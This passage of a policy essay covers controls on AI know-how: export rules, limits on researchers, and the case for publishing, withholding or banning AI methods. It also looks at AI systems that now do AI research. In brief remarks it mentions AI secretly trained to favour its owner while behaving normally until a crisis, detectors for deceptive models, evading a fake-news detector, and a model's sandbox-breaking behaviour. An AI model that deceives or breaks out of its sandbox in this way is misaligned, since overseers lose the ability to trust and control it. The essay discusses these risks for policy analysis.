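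According to ChinaTalk, China's Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, and a security review led by the state planning agency then resulted in its reversal. The government relied on its power to review investments. Announcement No. 48 would give it another route, because exporters must register any transfer of control over listed technology to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk expects that once the catalogue is final, a similar sale will need an export licence, even if the company has moved its headquarters. The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) points out that it is still unsettled how the rule on control applies to investors who buy only a minority share.

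Reversing a sale can return the shares and software, but it doesn't by itself stop Manus's engineers from resigning and joining Meta individually. To prevent that, a government has to restrict the engineers themselves.

### Vetting, travel and changing jobs

The measures differ a great deal in legal force.

| Measure | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for sharing listed technology with foreign staff | United States | Law |
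| Entry ban on some Chinese graduate students and researchers | United States | Law, from 2020 |
| Ban on foreign nationals working on frontier models | United States | Discussed, according to KEYT, then dropped |
| Ban on AI research with Chinese organisations | United States | Proposed in a Senate bill, 2025 |
| Advice to leading AI researchers to avoid the United States | China | Reported, 2025 |
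| Refusal to enforce non-compete agreements | California | Law |

The entry ban dates from May 2020, when President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military modernisation. President Biden kept it. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would go much further by forbidding Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese organisations. Keeping all foreign nationals away from frontier models, an idea KEYT described, would have affected far more people already working in American laboratories.

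Vetting would be less drastic. Officials could check a researcher's background, finances and foreign ties before they join a sensitive project. Officials already do something similar when a company applies for a deemed-export licence, since the application describes the employee as well as the technology. But a background check can find only existing problems, and someone who passes may still move to a rival two years later for ordinary reasons.

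Keeping foreigners out would harm American AI, which depends on them. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working in the United States, 38% had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in America. If a ban sent many of those Chinese graduates home, they would take with them the tacit knowledge that it was meant to keep from China.

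The United States has made that mistake before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties. Officials then prevented him from leaving the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. The delay may have made his knowledge of particular American projects less useful, but he could still organise and teach a new field.

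China's government has the opposite worry, that its own experts will leave or share what they know. In February 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and to report their plans beforehand if they went anyway. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them. The following month *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to the company. Chinese law lets officials stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security, but the government hasn't published a rule for AI researchers, so it is hard to know how many people these limits affect.

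California law makes it easier for know-how to move between companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. Since 1872 the state has refused to enforce most contracts that stop people from working in their profession, including non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a competitor for some time after leaving. An engineer can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. The engineer may not take files or disclose trade secrets, but courts won't block the move merely because the engineer is bound to remember something useful. Chinese law, by contrast, allows non-competes of up to two years for senior staff and others who know secrets, if the former employer pays them during that time.

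Michigan lifted its ban on non-compete agreements in 1985, apparently without meaning to. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) compared the state's inventors with those in states that kept similar bans, and found that Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers. The effect was largest for those with narrow specialities. California could probably slow the movement of specialists between its laboratories by lifting its own ban, though an 8% reduction is small. Doing so would also slow experts' moves to whichever laboratory was most careful about safety.

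### Can officials regulate ideas?

Many AI laws single out models by how much compute developers used to train them, because a very large training run needs a datacentre that officials can find. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a 2025 essay, considers what happens to such laws when developers make progress in other ways, such as better reasoning methods. Officials might then be tempted to control the methods themselves, but the essay warns that regulating ideas would be unworkable and open to abuse.

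Part of the problem is telling which ideas matter. In 2025, researchers submitted more than 20,000 papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Suppose ten of them contained an insight worth suppressing, and government reviewers caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging only 5% of the rest. These assumptions are generous, given how badly experts have judged such things in the past.

dangerous papers flagged = 10 × 0.9 = 9

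harmless papers flagged = 19,990 × 0.05 ≈ 1,000

More than 99% of the flagged papers would be harmless. The government would delay about a thousand researchers to stop nine of the ten dangerous papers, and the tenth would still get through. The decision also wouldn't bind reviewers abroad, so somebody in another country could publish the same ideas.

Vague rules create a danger of abuse because they give officials discretion. In *Bernstein*, the judges objected to licensing rules under which a programmer could wait indefinitely for an answer. China's top-ten threshold, with its open-ended list of measures, would let officials treat competing companies differently and find a justification afterwards. Controls on people create similar risks. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran a "China Initiative" against economic espionage, and several of its prosecutions of academics collapsed.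 Prosecutors dropped the case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, a year after charging him.

Supporters of controls can reply that a government can restrict specific technologies without regulating ideas in general. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, whose report influenced NSDD-189, suggested restricting university research only where a technology met all four of its conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, with a short path from science to use. It had to have direct military uses or involve techniques of production. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon. Finally, the United States had to be the only source of the knowledge, or the only other sources had to be friendly countries that guarded it equally well.

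Most published AI research fails the last condition, because Chinese laboratories know it too. But some unpublished results could meet all four conditions, with a current rival in place of the Soviet Union. The best candidates are the results of very large experiments, which are few enough to review properly. If a laboratory had 50 such results and five were worth protecting, reviewers with the same error rates would flag, on average, 4.5 of the important ones and 2.25 of the others, so two thirds of their decisions to restrict would be right.

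Controls like these could buy time even if they eventually failed. Judge Warren's order kept Morland's article out of print for half a year, although anyone determined enough could have assembled the information. In AI, half a year could be long enough to finish testing a model or repair software it might attack. The delay would be shorter if rivals were already close. Once the secret was out, the government would need to lift the restriction to avoid needlessly burdening its own researchers.

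Officials would still need the laboratory's help to learn which results exist. A company that wants to keep its methods secret has good reason to cooperate, but the government would then mostly be reinforcing precautions the company would take anyway. The law adds most when the company and the government want different things, such as when a laboratory wants to license its methods to a foreign partner, sell itself to a foreign buyer or save money on security. If the laboratory wants to publish its methods, American officials would have to persuade it not to, or persuade a court to block publication, a step that no higher court ever approved in *Progressive*.

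## Should know-how be shared, withheld or not developed?

American and Chinese law leave most decisions about AI know-how to the people who produce it, and experts disagree about what those people should do. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argued that the answer depends on the kind of openness. A laboratory can publish its safety techniques and goals while keeping its source code, data and best training methods secret. Openness also comes in degrees, and at the extreme he imagined a laboratory with webcams and microphones always on, so that outsiders could follow research conversations and join in.

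He judged each kind mainly by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make an extremely capable AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever controls such an AI to use it for the common good.

| What a developer is open about | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Useful techniques spread faster, and outsiders can examine them | A closer race just before AGI | Good for now, probably bad in the final stages |
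| Safety techniques and known risks | More people can improve and use them | They may reveal other know-how | Good |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may speed up | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals have less to fear, so cooperation is easier | Few | Generally good |

Whether publishing science and code is desirable depends on how far ahead one looks. In the near term, publishing lets more people use existing techniques at little cost, and Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was desirable. Over a longer period, a law that forced companies to publish might discourage them from investing in research, since they could no longer profit from keeping ideas secret. But a single laboratory that chose to publish would probably speed up progress.

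Whether faster progress is good in the long run depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to arrive soon, if it could greatly extend their lives. Giving future generations equal weight makes avoiding a catastrophe much more important than avoiding a few years' delay.

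### A smaller margin for safety

If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expected openness to put more laboratories near the front and to shrink the gap between first and second. Some safety work may have to wait until the rest of the system exists, and a team with a short lead could lose it by stopping to do that work.

The leader might also need to choose a safe design that performs worse than an unsafe one. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower. By Tadepalli's pooled estimate, the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the lead a developer would need to absorb such a handicap is:

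log 100 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 5 years

A developer with a four-month lead, roughly the lag of open-weight models, could adopt a safer design that cost about 36% more to run (2.5^(4/12) ≈ 1.36) without falling behind. A safety measure that added more than this to running costs would put the developer behind unless its rivals adopted the measure too.

This is a good reason to want the leader to have some slack, but a company could also use it to pursue profits or build a more capable model. Openness can also make a race less intense, because developers who expect to share the benefits whoever wins have less reason to cut corners. Bostrom suggested that a project could publish freely at first and stop when the dangerous stage came. But he acknowledged that if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, others have little reason to trust its promise to share AGI.

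Some leading companies have since followed roughly this course. Google published the transformer in 2017, and in 2024 OpenAI withheld most of what it knew about training o1. But OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason, which suggests that companies may stop sharing know-how when secrecy becomes profitable, whether or not research has reached the dangerous stage.

### Does openness spread control?

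Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AGI, but he worried that some technologies may favour attackers so strongly that spreading them is disastrous. For example, if almost anyone could cheaply design a microorganism that would devastate the natural environment, and protecting against it cost far more, each additional independent group with the technology would make a release more likely.

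Developers who share code and algorithms will probably build similar AI systems, and those systems may all have the same flaw. Having many systems may therefore not help, because the others might fail to restrain one that went wrong.

Openness doesn't necessarily favour small groups. When algorithms are public, computing power matters more, and most of it belongs to governments and rich companies. Openness could help small groups if AGI needed only one last insight and the necessary chips were already plentiful. A small group could then start from everyone else's work and add the missing piece, whereas under secrecy it would have to make every discovery itself, which heavily favours large laboratories. Bostrom couldn't tell which situation was more likely. The regression by Mertens and colleagues attributes most performance at the frontier to compute, which points towards the situation where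 openness favours those with the most computing power.

### When publication helps the defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the larger versions for months because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that attackers could build their own models and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show how easy it was to replicate.

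Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noticed that both sides had borrowed their ideas from computer security, where researchers usually give the software's maker time to fix a flaw before they publish it. This works because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw even if no one publishes it.

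Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. The problem is worse in nuclear science, because the design of a machine for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons.

Shevlane and Dafoe set out what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker gains from a paper only if they could not have found the idea themselves but are able to use it. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain only if an effective remedy exists and people can afford to adopt it. The form of publication matters too:

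- A scientific insight helps skilled groups that had just missed it.
- Code helps less skilled groups, because skilled ones could write it themselves.
- Weights help groups that can't afford to train a model.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. People who misuse AI often exploit social habits, which can't be patched like software. In one fraud, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is too useful to give up, and software that could detect the fake would have to listen to everyone's calls.

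Researchers often justify publishing by arguing that someone else will soon publish the same result. Joliot's team reasoned partly this way in 1939. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That makes sense if other researchers might follow their example, but holding back achieves very little if a competitor is certain to publish next week.

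The conclusion is less convincing for some newer dangers. Programmers can patch the software flaws that a model finds, so sharing those flaws with them can help defence. Biological weapons are a stronger case for secrecy, because some diseases still have no vaccine. The framework is hardest to apply to a general training method, because defenders can't prepare a remedy for a method that might contribute to many different attacks or to none. Shevlane and Dafoe also deal mainly with deliberate misuse and leave out benefits such as economic growth, so a publication could fail their test and still do more good than harm.

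### Mistakes that powerful people want to keep

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College who had chaired a research laboratory, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy eventually weakens the side that uses it. He was writing about military technology during the Cold War. He accepted that publishing helps an adversary, but thought an open society gains even more from its own openness in a long peacetime rivalry.

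His main reason concerns what he calls "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for prestige, politics or money. Unlike ordinary errors, these can't be corrected without embarrassing someone important. In open science, critics attack them at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political fight, and the winner may simply be the person with more influence.

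A laboratory building AGI could easily become attached to mistaken beliefs. For instance, its leaders might have told investors that their safety method works, and staff who doubted it would have few outsiders to appeal to. Bostrom noted that developers find out quickly if their AI is less capable than they thought, because it fails at tasks. They get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking about safety can last longer.

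Kantrowitz made an exception for emergencies because a new wartime organisation recruits people with good habits from open institutions, and these habits take time to decay. He thought the United States would have done much worse in the Second World War if it had entered with a secrecy system already old and corrupt.

He gave few examples, and some of the history contradicts him. The National Security Agency dates from 1952 and had discovered differential cryptanalysis by 1974, so two decades of secrecy had not ruined its research. Companies also develop successful products in private. Customers soon complain about a product that works badly, but they may not notice one that is dangerous only in rare circumstances, so his argument is more persuasive for judging whether an AGI is safe than for making it capable.

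METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used information from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to produce a report on the risk of losing control of AI. In July 2026 a member of its staff described the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to justify each question in advance. It could ask whether the companies' models reasoned in neuralese, and all four said they didn't use such designs, but it couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

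The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a small group within METR could discuss all of it. When more people joined, they raised many points the group had missed. This suggests that outsiders improve the analysis, although it's unclear from the post whether any of those points changed METR's conclusions. METR also has a professional interest in getting more access.

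### Publish the methods, guard the weights

The AI Futures Project compares four arrangements in the transparency proposals for its AI 2040 plan. The first three assume that the United States and China have agreed to regulate AI together, and that each can check how the other uses its chips. The project also made rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under each of them.

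To illustrate the guesses, suppose legal projects triple the efficiency of their methods every year for three years, a 27-fold improvement. If the leaked share applies on a logarithmic scale, a covert project that makes no discoveries of its own becomes 27^(leaked share) times as efficient.

| Arrangement | Who can see new methods | Guess at the share that leaks | Covert project's gain over three years |
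|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, almost immediately | 67% | 9.1-fold |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and government auditors inside a guarded site; others get edited reports | 47% | 4.7-fold |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave the site or send information out | 14% | 1.6-fold |
| Halt | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | Not applicable | None |

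The guesses depend on what future progress consists of. Outsiders can easily copy a new architecture, but they would have more trouble copying an enormous dataset or software designed together with a particular chip. The AI Futures Project therefore expects only about two thirds of the progress to leak even when the methods are public. Filtered transparency doesn't reduce the leak by much because researchers remember what they have learned when they go home. The project calls the figures very rough and says its members aren't security experts.

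Under its preferred arrangement, total research transparency, companies would still own their datacentres, but anyone could buy computing time in them, run experiments on the latest models and read the code. The weights and some of the data and training settings would stay inside. Data could leave at only about 1 megabyte a second, which would slow the theft of weights but not of a written method.

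The project would guard the weights because a stolen model would immediately help criminals and covert projects, and because it thinks protecting them is feasible. It considers it incredibly difficult to protect methods from the strongest states, which is the task at RAND's highest security level. It would rather prevent companies from developing dangerous new methods. Regulators would limit the pace of algorithmic research and steer companies towards improvements that come from more computing power. Publication would help by removing the profit from techniques such as neuralese.

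The main reason for publishing is that the AI Futures Project fears bad regulation more than it fears covert projects. Officials who have to decide whether a training method is safe would otherwise depend on the company that wants to use it. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could point out mistakes. Some invented figures show what this judgement depends on:

| Hypothetical risk of catastrophe | Methods withheld | Methods published | Published, with a worse leak |
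|---|---|---|---|
| From legal projects that regulators misjudge | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| From covert projects | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Total | 11% | 10% | 12% |

Publishing is safer under the figures in the second column and more dangerous under those in the third. Nobody can estimate the real figures well enough to know which column is closer to them.

Covert projects would be short of chips. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large datacentres that governments could require companies to declare. A secret project with the other 1% couldn't keep up with the legal ones, but it might not need to keep up to train a dangerous model. If 10²⁶ FLOP were enough with today's methods, methods nine times as efficient would need only about 10²⁵ FLOP.

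In the *AI 2040* plan, companies come close to a breakthrough in continual learning, which would let a model learn new skills on the job. The public debates it because it would be very valuable but would undermine pre-release safety tests. Yet the breakthrough would also be a "huge gift" to any covert project. A commenter on *AI 2040* suspects that researchers who are free to communicate will eventually publish a method efficient enough to defeat the limits on computing power. The plan's limits on algorithmic research are meant to make this less likely, but if they failed, nobody could withdraw the published method.

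### The case for withholding

Withholding avoids that irreversible mistake, since a laboratory can publish a secret later. It could also delay groups that would misuse AI, and it might keep a rival state from building AGI first. Those who worry most about China argue that the United States has to prepare well before it knows how much secrecy it will need. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that developers can't add proper security later, because essential infrastructure takes years to build and nobody can redesign chips quickly. It recommends a new datacentre designed for security from the start, and counterintelligence operations to disrupt similar projects abroad.

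The point about preparation is sound, even for someone who hopes never to use the secure datacentre. The wider plan is riskier because a country that sees a rival building a secret AGI project and sabotaging foreign ones may well start its own. Barnett and Scher rate a government-run American project as low-risk for misuse but high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are their own judgement, and their organisation favours a halt.

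More security can make the world less stable. Barnett and Scher examine a situation in which great powers deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. This requires security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for governments to monitor and interfere with one another's progress. A country whose project became impenetrable might frighten its rivals into attacking while they still could.

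Strong security can also attract more investment in a race. If anyone could steal a model as soon as a company finished training it, companies would have little reason to pay for it. If theft were impossible, the winner could keep everything. Suppose that a successful model would earn a company $100 billion if nobody steals it and $5 billion if somebody does:

expected revenue = (1 − chance of theft) × 100 + chance of theft × 5

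If better security cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 10%, expected revenue rises from $52.5 billion to $90.5 billion. The company could then justify spending up to 72% more, and so could its competitors.

These invented figures also suggest why investors put so much money into laboratories that state hackers could probably break into. If the model cost $10 billion to develop, the company would still expect a profit unless the chance of theft exceeded about 95%. Many thefts would also cost the company less than the formula implies, because a foreign intelligence service can't easily take its customers. Security probably encourages investment somewhat, but poor security also affects the race, because each theft brings a follower closer to the leader. Anyone worried mainly about terrorists getting the model would want strong security regardless of these effects.

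### Who knows, and who can check

Secrecy may work better against a country's own citizens than against its rivals. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from nearly all of Congress but not from Soviet spies. If a laboratory developed AGI in secret, perhaps only its leaders, a few technical teams and some officials would know. They could train the system to serve their own interests, and nobody else would know to object.

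A company could tell legislators what its AI can do without explaining how to train one. Bostrom would class this as openness about capabilities and plans, which he thought would help society prepare. But it wouldn't reveal whether the AI had been secretly trained to favour its owner, because such a system might behave normally until a crisis. Detecting this might require the training data and records, the know-how a laboratory most wants to protect.

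Auditors could inspect those records in private. The AI Futures Project objects that auditors may be overworked, or may share the political bias that a company has trained into its model. It also wants several companies in different countries to have similarly powerful AI, so that no one group can dominate. Publishing methods would help lagging companies catch up, but would help the owners of large datacentres most. Members of the public could read the training code but still couldn't train a frontier model. Publication would therefore mainly help the public monitor those in control, and control itself might spread to only a few more companies and governments.

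### The case for not developing some insights

MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes that nobody should look for certain insights. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the team drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train a new one with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

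The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They think a cap on computing power would otherwise wear away. If methods improve threefold a year, the time until a developer can do with 10²² FLOP what now takes 10²⁴ is:

log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips without monitoring, enough to perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. If methods improved tenfold a year, in two years an unapproved training run could match the largest run that the treaty allows today. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

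Sudden advances worry them more than steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors could prepare for a steady decline but might get no warning of a sudden drop. A completely different approach to AI might also need so few chips that inspectors enforcing the treaty couldn't detect it.

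Secrecy would not stop the laboratory that discovered a dangerous method from using it. A research ban would apply to that laboratory too. It might also let some tacit skill fade, as MacKenzie and Spinardi thought would happen if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons.

Inspectors would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and checking that approved training runs used only familiar methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. They want narrow restrictions that exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

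Watching tens of thousands of people for years is a serious intrusion, and a government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This gives people who expect superintelligence soon a reason to accept the surveillance, but the reason is weaker for anyone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away or expects courts and governments to restrain its owners.

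A country can't get the same benefit by acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Even a joint American and Chinese halt would gain only a couple of years unless other countries took part. They acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for the treaty, and propose starting with transparency and building trust in stages.

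Another difficulty is that the treaty would last until researchers had solved the main safety problems, which could take decades. Capability research sometimes helps safety, so a ban could block some of the research needed to lift it. But if safety researchers can learn most of what they need from existing models, the treaty would give them far more time than they have now.

### What the disagreement depends on

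Much of the dispute is about facts, but people also disagree about how much weight to give present and future generations. The table lists the questions whose answers would most change someone's preferred policy.

| Crux | Publishing looks better if | Withholding looks better if |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous are covert projects? | They lack the chips to use what they learn | A good method makes a small number of chips enough |
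| How well does secrecy work? | Rivals get most methods within months anyway | Important methods stay secret for years |
| Do outsiders improve safety decisions? | They find serious faults that insiders and auditors miss | A few trusted auditors find nearly as many |
| How far does secrecy concentrate power? | Insiders could misuse AGI without anyone noticing | Courts, legislators and auditors could stop them |

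Someone who thinks both that covert projects are dangerous and that secrets leak quickly can't rely on either publishing or withholding know-how. This is close to MIRI's position. The AI Futures Project also expects secrets to leak, but it worries less about covert projects and hopes to slow dangerous research without stopping all large-scale work, though its scenario includes a halt of about six months in 2029.

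A single policy may not suit every method, because the results of very large experiments will probably stay secret longer than simple ideas that people can test on a few chips. Laboratories gain little by restricting their own researchers to protect the simple ideas.

### Sharing safety methods selectively

Safety techniques are the easiest kind of know-how to agree to share. Bostrom thought sharing them was clearly good, provided they didn't reveal too much else. A laboratory that found a reliable way to stop its models from deceiving people would benefit if its rivals used it too, since one of them might build AGI first. Outsiders could also test the technique without its inventors' pride and financial interest.

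Even here, the developer has to choose what to share and with whom. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that could write and detect fake news articles. When they removed the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe give this as a reason not to make such tools freely available. They suggest that researchers could put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those selectively, or share some knowledge only among scientists.

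A laboratory that built a detector for deceptive behaviour could publish how often it works and give the tool to other developers and independent testers. A safety method that also made training much cheaper would be harder to share safely. The laboratory could explain it privately to rivals that agreed to use it for safety, but it could hardly stop them from using the savings to train a larger model.

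A METR staff member writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence would prefer total transparency but expects to settle for outside audits, because making everything public would destroy very valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China. The post recommends placing more evaluators inside companies, where they can see details that the public can't. In METR's first attempt, a single employee spent three weeks without telling his own manager what he learned. He could examine secret material without publishing it, but he had to decide what mattered without his colleagues' help.

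Full transparency could also discourage some safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks companies might avoid looking for bad behaviour in their models if everyone would immediately see the results. Airlines and regulators faced a similar problem with pilots' mistakes, and created confidential reporting systems so that people could admit errors without being punished. AI laboratories could report failed safety tests to one another on similar terms, then publish the lessons after repairing the models.

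## What changes when AI systems do the research?

The proposals to publish, guard or ban AI methods mostly assume people do the research. A model that can do research is a finished system that also supplies know-how, so the two are harder to separate. How much harder depends on what the model can do. If it only explains published methods, it adds little to a good textbook. If it can write and debug training code, it replaces some of the engineers a company would otherwise have to hire. If it can find new methods, whoever runs it gets know-how nobody had before.

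### How much of the work AI systems do

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its model Claude. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

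Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and separate copies of Claude rated the level of automation. This method has an obvious weakness, since an AI system is judging how much of the work AI systems do.

Even if the ratings are right, leading a quarter of the work has a limited effect on its own. Suppose that Claude's 26% took no time at all and everything else took as long as before:

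speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

To double the pace, AI assistance would also have to make the other 74% of the work about 1.5 times as fast.

OpenAI claimed in September to have built an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had described GPT-6 Astra as one when the company launched it.

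AI systems still seem to have weak judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's findings from a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November. The model was highly capable at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but it showed pervasive failures of judgement, such as citing work that was only loosely relevant and overestimating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. An AI research agent with the same faults might waste computing power on ideas that others had already tried.

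Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October, the best two scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, it tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). These tasks don't involve building models, so the results are better evidence of general reliability than of skill in training AI.

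### Has research become twice as fast?

The best outside evidence on the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

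*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Employees guessed that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. An employee who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

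Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. In September Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the model well below its human researchers and said the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends.

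On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. The November announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it doesn't show that the September finding was wrong when Anthropic made it. But METR thinks Anthropic may have been late to notice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning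 threshold.

### An account instead of an expert

The laser builders Collins studied needed contact with someone who had built a working laser. A company with chips but few experienced engineers can now pay for an AI agent that writes training code, runs it and looks for the fault when it fails. Agents are better suited to AI research than to laser physics because the experiments run on computers, so an agent can do them as well as read about them. EleutherAI worked on its training code for more than a year, and a similar group could probably hand much of that work to agents today.

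Customers of a public model get mostly general engineering skill. The model is unlikely to contain details of a laboratory's data mix or failed experiments unless the laboratory trained it on them. It would therefore help most with a project whose leaders know what they want to build but lack people to build it. But anyone with access to a model that a laboratory trained on its own code, experiment logs and staff discussions might learn more than any one engineer could tell them, including some of the knowledge that Collins thought belonged to groups.

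A restriction on people also becomes less effective if a model can do part of their job. A government could keep a foreign engineer out of a laboratory, but the engineer's employer abroad might still rent access to a capable model. The model's developer could refuse to serve that employer or block certain requests, but requests for help with training a model look much like ordinary programming. Fable 5.2's classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Extending these classifiers to AI research would inconvenience many harmless customers, and anyone running an open-weight model could ignore the restriction.

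### Stealing a researcher along with the model

If a stolen model can do research, the thief can use it to develop a successor instead of being left with a model that becomes outdated. The thief would not need to steal every method separately, because the model could rediscover some of them and perhaps find new ones.

A thief who stole an AI model would still need chips to do research with it. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's datacentre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI datacentre. A thief with 7% of Anthropic's capacity could run about 2,100 such agents, which would have correspondingly fewer experiments to learn from. The thief would have trouble overtaking Anthropic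 but could keep improving the stolen model, which would otherwise go out of date.

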